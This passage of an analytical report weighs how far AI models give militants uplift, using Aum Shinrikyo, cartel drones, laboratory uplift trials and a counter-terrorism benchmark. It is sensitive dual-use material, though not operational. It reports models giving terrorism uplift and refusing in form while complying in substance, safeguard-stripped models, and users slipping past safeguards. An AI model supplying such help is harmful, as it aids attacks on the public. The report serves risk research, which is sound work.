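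### Allies and deaths

Contact with other groups could also make a group more dangerous without giving it a new tactic. *The Nature of the Beast* (Asal and Rethemeyer 2008) found that a terrorist group's connections to other groups predicted how many people it killed. Its size, ideology and control of territory did too, but its age and state sponsorship did not. *Dilettantes, Ideologues, and the Weak* (Asal and Rethemeyer 2008) found that larger groups and those with more allies were more likely to kill at least one person.

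Asal and Rethemeyer later repeated the analysis with Brian Phillips, using better data that recorded changes in each group from year to year. *Friends, Enemies, and Rivals* covered 580 organisations between 1998 and 2007. Groups with more allies killed more people, but rivalries probably mattered even more. The paper's explanation is that competing groups try to outdo each other to attract support. If that is right, rivalry can make groups deadlier even when they learn nothing.

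Scholars disagree about whether the number of allies or their quality matters more. Horowitz and Philip Potter found that ties to well-connected groups mattered, and that the number of allies made no difference once they accounted for those ties. Asal and colleagues found instead that a simple count of direct ties fitted the data better. This disagreement matters for comparing allies with an AI adviser. If a few expert groups provide most of the benefit, their knowledge may be scarce and hard to replace. If any ally helps, the benefit may come from things that most allies can provide, such as weapons, hiding places or extra fighters.

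Neither result shows that alliances cause deaths, because successful groups also attract allies. Kahn, in a draft chapter on militant alliances, cites evidence that groups holding territory are more likely to have an alliance, and territory itself predicts lethality. Some of the apparent effect of alliances may therefore reflect strength the groups already had. Asal and colleagues also list what allies exchange, including intelligence, bomb-making expertise, weapons and joint operations. An uplift estimate will be too high if it attributes the whole alliance effect to knowledge and assumes that AI could supply it.

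### Cartel drones

The recent spread of armed drones shows how easy it is to credit contact between groups without checking whether the dates fit. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that drug cartels in Mexico carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. In July 2025, journalists reported that Ukrainian counterintelligence was investigating whether people linked to Latin American cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion, a unit for foreign volunteers, to learn to fly attack drones.

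Kempkey and colleagues use the case as an example of skills moving out of a war zone, but they acknowledge that the growth came before the reports. The jump from 5 attacks to 107 also happened before anyone could have trained in the legion, which Ukraine set up soon after Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022. If cartel members did go to Ukraine, they were probably trying to improve at something their organisations already did.

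Other explanations fit the early growth in cartel drone attacks better than training in Ukraine does. Cheap commercial drones were on sale in Mexico, as they had been in Iraq, where Islamic State had already shown that they could be used in attacks. Cartels also fight each other, so once one used drones, its rivals had a reason to copy it. The figures only count attacks, so they can't show which of these explanations is right or whether the operators were getting better. Training in Ukraine could still make a large difference later, because a war between two armies produces far more experience with drones than any cartel could gain alone.

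### How to recognise AI's effect

If AI began to replace contact between groups, techniques should start to appear in groups with no known ties to earlier users, or appear there sooner. This change would be easier to see than any change among linked groups, where techniques could hardly spread much faster if devices really moved from Iraq to Afghanistan within a month. A statistical study like Horowitz's should also find that links to an experienced group predict adoption less well for new techniques than they did for suicide bombing.

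Commercial products could also explain why the same technique appears in unconnected groups. Ten groups may use the same drone because each of them bought it. A better test would be a technique that takes real instruction to learn and that no new product has made easier. Investigators would also need to rule out hidden contact between groups, which is difficult because militants conceal their ties, and to find evidence that the group had consulted an AI model. Shared mistakes would help to identify transfer between groups, since two groups that solve a problem separately are unlikely to make the same unnecessary error. However, groups that consulted the same model might all repeat its errors without ever having met.

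AI use can spread through contact, as it has between jihadist groups, so a group with more ties to others may get help from AI earlier and use it better. The number of ties would then still predict which groups learned quickly, even if much of their learning came from AI.

An AI adviser without working safeguards could supply much of what groups have learned from one another's descriptions. It could translate a foreign manual, explain it to people with less experience than its writer assumed, and suggest why a copied technique was failing, even for groups with no cash or territory to offer a human teacher. It could not ship finished bombs, as Iran did, provide a haven, or join a cell and correct its members, as Arab fighters reportedly did for the Taliban. It would also have little information about a new method that its inventors had kept secret. An AI model might have helped people understand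 the film from Iraq once it was online, but it could have done little to shorten the five years before that.

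## Why chemical and biological weapons programmes struggled

Militants can learn about roadside bombs from many people who have made them, but hardly anyone outside governments has made a working chemical or biological weapon, so a group that wants one usually has no experienced teacher. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried harder than any other group. Its biological weapons failed, and its chemical weapon killed far fewer people than the cult intended. Some scholars argue from such cases that these weapons require skill that nobody can get from documents. Others reply that the barrier was never that high and that AI models can now supply much of the skill.

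### What Aum had and what it did

Shoko Asahara founded Aum Shinrikyo as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties there and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia (Bleek, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) gives estimates of 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide. Asahara's inner circle included a physicist, a virologist, a chemist and a doctor, and the cult spent millions of dollars on its weapons. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) asked why a group with such resources and such dedicated members had failed.

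The best evidence comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), a study by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security. Between 2008 and 2012 they interviewed former members, some of them on death row. Prison interviews lasted an hour at most and could not be recorded, and the head of the biological programme never spoke to the researchers. Earlier accounts had even less evidence. John Parachini, who wrote RAND's case study of Aum, found that published knowledge of the biological work depended heavily on news reports and court testimony.

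Aum turned towards mass violence after it stood for parliament in 1990. The campaign cost about $7 million, and Asahara won 1,783 of some 500,000 votes. He then ordered his followers to obtain a biological weapon. That year they released what they believed was botulinum toxin near the Imperial Palace, the parliament building, two American naval bases and other targets, and in 1993 they tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo. Nobody appears to have fallen ill. One member slipped into a tank of the supposed toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms.

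The chemical programme did better, though it fell short of Asahara's hope of hastening the end of the world. Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor, listed 12 chemical attacks between November 1993 and the spring of 1995, nine of them on individual critics and rivals. Many of the 12 failed, but two attacks with the nerve agent sarin, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killed 20 people, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The subway attack killed 13 of them and sent about 6,000 people to hospital.

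### Loyal members in the wrong jobs

Roughly a dozen people in Aum's inner circle ran the research, supervised production and carried out the attacks. Ordinary members helped staff the workshops, often without knowing what they were making. This protected the secret, but Danzig and colleagues argue that it also cut the cult off from people who could have helped. Aum could not advertise for a bacteriologist as a company would, so it chose whichever trusted believer seemed closest to qualified.

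Aum chose Seiichi Endo, who had done graduate research on viruses, for its biological programme. Both agents Aum tried to make came from bacteria, and Danzig and colleagues think Endo's knowledge of bacteria was mostly theoretical. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Richard Danzig said when the first edition of their report came out. The chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, worked in his own field and was unusually good at it. The difference between the two programmes may therefore be partly due to which scientists happened to join the cult.

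Danzig and colleagues point out that the chemical programme also relied on more common engineering knowledge and on supplies that were easier to buy, and that its chemists could find out quickly whether their product worked. By contrast, Aum never established what was wrong with its biological agents. Endo blamed the equipment that released them, others blamed the agents themselves, and secrecy made it hard to get a second opinion. CNAS adds that leaders exaggerated the progress of their own projects to please Asahara. Asahara concluded from the failures that the United States had talked up biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

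In RAND's terms, Aum was much better at acquiring knowledge than at interpreting it. Danzig and colleagues found that the cult had little trouble getting relevant information.

### Rank and haste

Rank in the cult depended largely on devotion. Endo stood near the top because of his religious progress and his success at raising money, and his programme survived repeated failures. Tsuchiya was a quiet junior member with little authority. In April 1994 a superior reprimanded him for objecting to a production method that others preferred but he considered worse. This account comes from Tsuchiya, who may have wanted to blame somebody else for the poor results, but Danzig and colleagues reached the same general view of how rank distorted the work.

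Asahara demanded attacks at once, and the leaders set production targets that the cult could not meet. About 100 members helped to build and run a sarin factory. They rushed the construction, and in July 1994 a serious accident released toxic liquid inside and outside the building. Fumihiro Joyu, a senior member, tried but failed to recruit a Russian engineer who had experience of making sarin. The cult had met senior Russian politicians and bought a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union, but it was isolated on the question that mattered most to its programme, how to make sarin. Danzig and colleagues found no evidence that Russians had contributed to its method. Aum shut the factory in December 1994, and the sarin it used in its attacks came from laboratory work.

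### Police who barely looked

The Japanese police did little to stop any of this. In 1989 a lawyer who had challenged the cult vanished from his home with his wife and baby son. Although an Aum badge was found there, the police still left the group largely alone.

Even so, light police pressure disrupted the cult's work a great deal. In autumn 1990 the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but the cult took the arrests as a sign of a coming raid and dismantled its facilities. Another set of biological attacks stopped after neighbours complained about a smell and the police visited. Fear of discovery also led the cult to destroy its purest sarin a few months before the subway attack. When it expected a raid in March 1995, it attacked in a hurry with less pure sarin. Police pressure therefore triggered the attack but probably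 also saved many lives.

Nobody can know what Aum would have achieved with more time. Nakagawa thought it would have been mass-producing sarin within a few years. Danzig and colleagues emphasise that the cult persisted with these weapons and changed its approach after each failure. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the same research, is more reassured by the biological programme. Aum faced several obstacles there, and any one of them would probably have stopped it even if it had overcome the others. But he also thinks that Aum's own incompetence caused much of the trouble, and that a later group might be more competent.

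### Skills that documents leave out

Aum's failure with biological agents fits an argument that the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made about nuclear weapons in 1995. They argued that bomb design depends heavily on tacit knowledge, so if governments stopped designing bombs and the last designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a sense be uninvented. A later government would have the documents but would need to rediscover much of the skill.

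An article in The Independent gave the example of the wartime American bomb project. Its physicists expected the hard part to be producing enough nuclear material. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised the physicist Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

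Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley extended the argument to biology in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), drawing on interviews with scientists from the Soviet and American programmes. Living organisms behave unpredictably, which makes specialised skill especially important. Teams build that skill by working together and sharing what they find, while a secret programme has to keep people apart. Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), criticised American intelligence analysts for concentrating on equipment and published methods and neglecting the people and working conditions needed to use them. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, Aum's secrecy was a main cause of its lack of skill.

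State programmes are imperfect evidence about terrorists, however. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis notes that a government that wants a nuclear bomb needs, among other things, nuclear material, several kinds of specialist, money, a test site and institutions that can manage a huge construction project. A government that lacks several of these may fail for reasons that have little to do with know-how. Terrorists may also accept a weapon too unreliable for an army, since it could still kill enough people to satisfy them.

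### The case that the barrier is overstated

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND), Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety tests of AI models rest on the mistaken assumption that biological weapons require tacit knowledge. They describe people without formal training, such as the Oslo bomber Breivik, who succeeded at difficult technical work by following documents. They also present exchanges with AI models and conclude that models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. They add that existing tests overlook the help models give to people who are already skilled.

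Breivik is a weak example for their purpose because he made explosives, which don't require working with living organisms. His success, like McVeigh's, also says little about how many people fail with the same instructions. The exchanges are stronger evidence, and models have improved a great deal since. But the exchanges show that a model can give good instructions, not that a person could carry them out.

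The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a more specific reason to think the barrier is falling, which is that models can now use images or audio of a user's work to help find what has gone wrong, and can supply some tacit knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that a model connected to software tools, so that it can plan and act on results, can do more than the same model alone. Harmouch (2026), in The Washington Quarterly, looks beyond know-how and argues that three factors are eroding the technical barriers that once limited such weapons to states.

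Two years earlier, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had been more sceptical, finding that the public models of the time did not meaningfully raise the risk of a biological attack beyond what internet access already allowed. Those models were much weaker than today's. The paper's other main point, which has held up better, was that information is only one part of the path to an attack, and that nobody had worked out in detail how much more likely an attack becomes when attackers have better information.

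### What each side needs to be true

Much of the disagreement is about how to define tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi, who define it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". This definition covers two very different kinds of skill. Some skills have not been set out explicitly only because nobody took the trouble, or because the knowledge is scattered across notes, papers and conversations. A model trained on a wide range of text that can answer a question about one particular failure may supply a lot of that knowledge. Other skills, such as a steady hand or an eye for when a step has gone right, come only from repetition.

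The table sets out what each side has to assume.

| Question | The barrier is high if | The barrier is overstated if | A possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did past programmes fail? | They had information and supplies but lacked skill | They mainly lacked supplies, time or competent managers | Compare programmes that had similar documents and supplies but different staff |
| What kind of skill was missing? | Skill that comes only from practice | Skill that nobody had written down in one place | See whether novices with a model can complete hard laboratory tasks as well as describe them |
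| Can a model replace a teacher? | A teacher has to be there to correct the work | Advice from a distance is enough for a determined learner | Compare novices taught by a model with novices taught by an expert |

The first test is the hardest to run because there have been few programmes and governments keep most of the records secret. Researchers can run the other two with harmless tasks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* uses such tasks to separate knowledge from bench skill, but few studies of this kind are public.

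Researchers often visit each other's laboratories to learn a difficult method. If AI models can pass on tacit knowledge, more laboratories should start reproducing these methods without visits. That would be good evidence that tacit knowledge is becoming less of a barrier for trained people, though it would show less about beginners.

Aum gives some support to both sides. Its virologist struggled with bacteria, as the tacit-knowledge argument predicts. But bad management and haste also set its work back a great deal, and a better-run group with the same scientists might have done better. The record makes it reasonable to believe that skill was a barrier before AI, but it cannot show how much of that barrier a current model removes.

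### Which groups seek such weapons

*Breaking taboos*, a study of 140 insurgent groups between 1998 and 2012, reports that such groups rarely pursue chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer (2012), in *Connections Can Be Toxic*, used public data to look for traits that predict which terrorist groups pursue chemical or biological weapons. Groups were more likely to pursue them if they were allied with other groups and based in authoritarian countries with relatively strong connections to the rest of the world. Religious ideology had no significant effect, although earlier case studies had suggested that it did.

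The finding about alliances has the same weakness as the link between al-Qaeda ties and suicide bombing, since a group that already wants such a weapon may seek allies. Intelligence agencies and journalists may also know more about well-connected groups, so they could miss obscure groups with a similar interest. The finding about religion is also uncertain, because when few groups pursue these weapons, a real effect can easily fail to reach statistical significance. The earlier case studies, however, could have overstated the role of religion if they leaned on Aum and al-Qaeda, two well-known religious groups.

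Aum does not fit the statistical profile, because it was based in a democracy and had no known militant allies. A tendency across many groups allows for exceptions, but Aum is also the group that went furthest in developing chemical and biological weapons.

*Breaking taboos* tracks groups over time and finds that those that attack cultural sites are more likely to pursue and use such weapons. One possible reason is that a group willing to break one widely shared rule is more willing to break another. That would explain which groups want the weapons, but not which could make them.

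*Jihadists' Use and Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, which compares al-Qaeda with Islamic State, also separates wanting a weapon from being able to make one. It proposes that use depends on leaders choosing it, on getting the material, and on technical ability. AI bears most directly on technical ability, but it might also affect the leaders' choice, since a group that thinks a weapon has become easy to make may try when it otherwise would not have. An estimate that covers only the chance of success misses this effect, and so would a statistical model fitted to groups from before 2012.

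### How little a few cases can show

Bleek counts only two known efforts outside governments to make and spread a biological weapon through the air, or to use anthrax as a weapon. One was Aum's, and the other was the series of anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI attributed the letters to a microbiologist at an army laboratory, who died before any trial. These two cases cannot separate the effect of skill from the effect of access. The FBI's suspect was a trained bacteriologist, unlike Aum's virologist, which fits the tacit-knowledge argument, but the suspect also had access to anthrax through work and was not under pressure to please a cult leader.

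A run of failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. If n groups make a serious attempt, each with the same chance of success, that chance could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) and all of them would still fail one time in twenty.

| Serious attempts, all failures | Chance of success still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |

Even ten failures in a row would not rule out a one-in-four chance that the next group succeeds. Groups also differ, so the next one to try may be much more or much less capable than those before it.

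Even the number of attempts is hard to establish. Nakagawa told Danzig and colleagues that Aum's 20 to 40 releases of supposed toxin in 1990 could count as 20 to 40 attacks, as one series, or as none, because the product was not the toxin. Danzig and colleagues had to correct their first edition, which had credited the sarin factory with a small output. They also warn against judging a group from one of its projects. Aum would have seemed strange and basically harmless to someone who knew only about its plan to mine uranium in Australia, but highly capable to someone who knew only about its chemical work. They offer their findings as hypotheses about other groups, and a single case can support little more than that.

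If its safeguards had not stopped it, an AI adviser could have given Aum a second opinion without letting another person into the secret, and this would have mattered more than extra facts. With no rank to protect, it could have questioned Endo's explanations for each failure. It might also have taught Endo, a virologist, some of the unwritten know-how he lacked, though how much of that a model can teach is disputed. But it would have had to rely on reports from people who exaggerated their progress, and Asahara would have had to listen to it, when his cult already ignored the good chemist it had. It could not have supplied experienced lab workers, sensible managers or protection from the police, whose few visits disrupted the programmes more than any shortage of information did.

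## What experiments show when people without training get AI help

Researchers can give volunteers a chatbot and set them harmless tasks that take some of the skills Aum's virologist needed. The first well-known studies used only written work. In 2024 RAND and OpenAI each compared people who had a model with people who had only the internet, and neither found a significant difference. The models they used are long out of date.

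### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) followed 153 novices through eight weeks of work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Half had a background in biological subjects, so many knew some theory but had little practice.

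The trial randomly assigned 76 participants to ordinary internet access and 77 to internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions, so the trial mainly measured what the models could contribute rather than how well their safeguards worked. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were assigned to a group. Both groups could read online forums but could not post questions, send messages or ask the staff for technical help.

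The five tasks imitated the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The first task was to measure small volumes of liquid accurately. The next three, the core tasks, were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. The last was to measure the amount of genetic material in a sample. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

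The main outcome Hong and colleagues chose in advance was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The counts for single tasks below are calculated from the ratios and differences they report.

| Outcome | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
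| Measuring liquids | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring genetic material | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

On the main outcome, the success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI help. The 95 per cent interval runs from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher, so the result is compatible with AI modestly lowering the success rate, having no effect or doubling it.

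AI came closest to a clear benefit in growing cells, where the difference just missed significance (P = 0.059). It became significant (P = 0.025) when Hong and colleagues looked only at the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because leaving people out after random assignment can make the two groups less alike, and the team tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance that one would look significant by luck.

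### Signs of a smaller benefit

The AI group did better on measures of partial progress. Hong and colleagues split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached each step except the final one in assembling DNA. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, and with fewer attempts. AI therefore seems to have helped people get started, which matters if beginners often give up because they don't know what to do first.

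After seeing the results, the team fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at all. Its estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32, although the observed ratio was below 1. The estimate is higher because the model assumes that AI affects the tasks in similar ways, so good results on some tasks raise the estimates for the others. That assumption is doubtful for assembling DNA, where the AI models often gave wrong answers.

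Those wrong answers help to explain why the benefit was small. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For assembling DNA, participants needed them to analyse sequences and recommend particular materials, and they often got both wrong. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but was no quicker to ask for the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a bad answer or think of the next question. This is a shortage of absorptive capacity, which a model can only partly make up for if the user cannot tell when the model is wrong.

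Over the trial, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it grew more confident that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource, presumably because a video shows what a technique looks like. People who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells.

More than half of the internet group, who had no AI, managed to grow cells, which was better than Hong and colleagues had expected. They had thought the task would be hard without a mentor because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. The result gives some support to the view that the tacit-knowledge barrier is overstated, at least for this technique.

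### What the trial could not have detected

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Experts and experienced forecasters in a companion survey predicted 12 and 27 per cent. The tasks were much harder than expected. Only nine people completed the core sequence, so the trial had little chance of detecting anything but a large effect.

The team calculated that the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. It had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17 per cent. So if AI had nearly doubled novices' success rate, the trial would probably have found no significant difference. The trial's result is still evidence against the very large gain that the planners had expected.

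The conditions were also easier than a militant's in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a supply of materials and reliable test results, which Aum never had for its biological agents. They also had no police to avoid. But they worked for at most 156 hours, less than the 200 hours that Breivik claimed to have spent just finding and reading instructions. They could not study at home, and they were not working for a cause. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do, and the ratio between the groups could also differ.

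The trial used models from mid-2025, and stronger ones arrived only in its last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. Models have improved greatly since the trial, and better models should give fewer wrong answers about DNA, but they would do less to reduce the need for practice.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports an earlier pilot that compared the same two conditions on a single common but complex task. Hong and colleagues say that earlier hands-on studies, including this one, had ten or fewer participants or were short. The pilot is useful as a test of the method but too small to confirm or contradict the larger trial.

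### Larger gains on a computer

AI made much more difference when novices did no hands-on work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and programming experience, did coding tasks and mostly worked in one condition throughout.

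In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent with AI, a relative uplift of about 3.4 and an absolute uplift of about 12 percentage points. The paper's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in success rates. The gain is large, though novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong.

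Novices with AI also scored higher than experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. On a test of practical virology problems, for example, novices with AI scored 28 per cent, experts 22 per cent and novices without AI 5 per cent. But the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not always recognise or accept a good answer.

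The exception, a long virology design problem, is especially relevant to militants. Novices with AI scored 53 per cent and those without it scored 58, a difference too small to mean much. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper that described the method. They think this turned the task from finding the right source into understanding it, which left AI less to add. It may also have mattered that the human participants did not receive one required part of the instructions and that the models sometimes refused to answer. Still, the explanation fits the history of militant learning, which suggests that a person who already has a good manual gains less from an adviser than one who has only a search engine.

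Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safeguards hardly hindered their participants, because 89.6 per cent of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. They based this figure largely on what participants wrote in their answers, and some may have had trouble without mentioning it. Some participants also had experience testing AI models, which most would-be attackers lack.

Hong's and Zhang's teams both used models from mid-2025. Their participants and tasks differed, so their results can't be compared precisely. But together the two studies suggest that models of that generation improved novices' performance much more on computer-based tasks than in laboratory work.

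### Trials of written plans

AI companies often test uplift by asking people to write a plan. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one such trial that Anthropic ran. Contractors in groups of eight to ten had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Anthropic's model Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials of this kind showed notable uplift, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

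Groups this small give imprecise results. Suppose scores within a group typically vary by about 15 points out of 100 (an invented figure). The difference between the averages of two groups of nine would then have a margin of error of about 15 points. Such a trial can detect a large gain but cannot distinguish a modest one from luck.

A plan's score is also a poor measure of its chance of working. If a project has ten essential steps and a plan gets nine right, a grader may give it 90 per cent, but the plan will fail unless somebody notices the mistake. Anthropic reported in 2025 that even the best plan in one of its trials contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. Average scores may therefore rise without improving the chance of success until the last serious errors disappear, after which that chance could rise quickly. Such trials also don't measure whether people would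 discover an error by trying the plan.

Anthropic also tested PhD-level biologists in a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview. Those with the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, though the graders judged none of the plans fully workable. This is stronger evidence of uplift than the novice trials have produced, but the participants already had the background to recognise a bad answer.

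In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports the model's test results at release, Anthropic judges that the model gives limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons. It is less sure how much the model might speed up people who already have expertise. The judgement is reasonable given the trials so far, but it applies to one model, and Anthropic has stronger ones.

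Uplift is harder to estimate from troubleshooting tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has found that models can now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. Such advice could have helped the Provisional IRA's engineers or Aum's biologists understand their failures. But test questions usually describe the fault clearly, whereas a novice has to notice what went wrong and report it accurately. In Hong's trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

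### A benchmark for terrorism

Almost all of this research is about biology, although most militants use bombs, guns and knives. In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based organisation that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, published a test that covers more of what militants do, the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) gives the main results. The organisation put almost 2,500 requests to 27 models and judged that about a third of the responses gave usable uplift beyond what a web search would easily find.

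Hadley (2026), the benchmark's director, explains the scoring in *Guardrails Under Test*, published in the Combating Terrorism Center's journal. The testers used software to run web searches equivalent to each request, then compiled what a competent person could have found in public sources in a similar time. They graded the model's response by how much it added to that material. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, they also had to consider whether the answer was accurate, since a confident but wrong answer gives no uplift.

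Hadley reports that 15 of the 27 models produced at least one answer on weapons of these kinds, or on explosives, that went beyond public information. Nine produced technically accurate instructions that somebody could act on. The models fully refused 57 per cent of all requests. In another 15 per cent, they opened with a refusal but then gave the information, so counting refusals by their opening words alone would overstate how safe the models were.

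The scoring is better than counting refusals, because a model that agrees to help but knows nothing useful is less dangerous than one that gives a good answer. But it measures uplift only from the text of the answers. Nobody in the test tried to use them, so we cannot tell from the results how much the chance of a successful attack would change.

The figure of one third also depends on which models the testers chose. Twenty-three of the 27 were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and some were small. Two were versions whose safeguards other people had removed, which complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. If every model received the same number of requests, those two would account for about 7 of the 43 percentage points of responses that were not full refusals. Most of the average therefore comes from the other models, but it still does not represent what a typical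 user of a popular chatbot would get.

Hadley calls every figure a lower bound. The testers asked single questions in English, with no follow-up, and covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse they had identified. Longer conversations would probably draw out more information, so the figures are a reasonable lower bound on what models will disclose. They are not a lower bound on how much attackers benefit, because an attacker may misunderstand a good answer or lack the skill or materials to use it.

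Hadley also argues that looking for a single decisive answer is a mistake, because small corrections and encouragement can add up over a long exchange. This is plausible, since Islamic State's coaches relied heavily on encouragement, but a test of single questions cannot measure this cumulative effect.

A later round covered more than 130 models and hundreds of requests. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported in October 2026 that three in five models failed, meaning they gave at least one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. This is a sensible standard for a safeguard, since an attacker can keep asking until something works, but it means the failure rate can't be compared with July's one third. A model that failed because of one answer could be nearly as safe as one that passed.

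Other tests measure only whether chatbots will help. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* describes a March 2026 investigation by CNN and the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. They posed as 13-year-olds on ten popular chatbots, and eight helped them plan violent attacks. The finding is alarming as a measure of safeguards, but it doesn't measure uplift because it includes no comparison with what the same user could have found elsewhere.

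### Which parts of learning the tests cover

RAND's account of organisational learning has four parts, and the tests cover them very unevenly.

| Design | Acquiring knowledge | Interpreting it | Distributing and storing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong's laboratory trial | Yes, people had to find methods and choose materials | Partly, they had to work out why attempts failed, but received reliable test results | No, everyone worked alone |
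| Zhang's computer tasks | Yes | A little, through questions about faults | No |
| Written plans | Yes | Hardly, because nobody tried the plan | No |
| Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark | Yes, but only what a model offers in one answer | No | No |

None of the human trials includes a teacher, so they can help estimate uplift for a person with nobody to ask, but not for a group that could send a member to train with another group. A third arm, in which an experienced technician taught novices in person or by message, would cover that second case.

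None of the trials follows a group that practises together for months while losing members. When people dropped out of Hong's trial, nobody else took over their work, whereas the Provisional IRA kept improving its mortars after its director of engineering went to prison. AI might make such losses less damaging, because a new member could read an arrested member's conversations with a model and continue the work. Those conversations could also give the police a detailed account of the group's work, as Islamic State's drone forms did for researchers.

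To test whether AI helps groups retain skills as well as acquire information, researchers could give teams a harmless laboratory project and replace some members halfway through. If teams with AI recovered faster than teams with only their own notes, that would be evidence that it does. Until someone runs such a trial, any figure for AI's effect on an organisation's learning has to come from experiments on people working alone.

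## How two Boko Haram factions took up AI

Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy, interviewed former Boko Haram members for *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI* (2026), the first field study of how an active militant group adopted AI. No trial has followed a group that, like Boko Haram, learns together for years while losing members.

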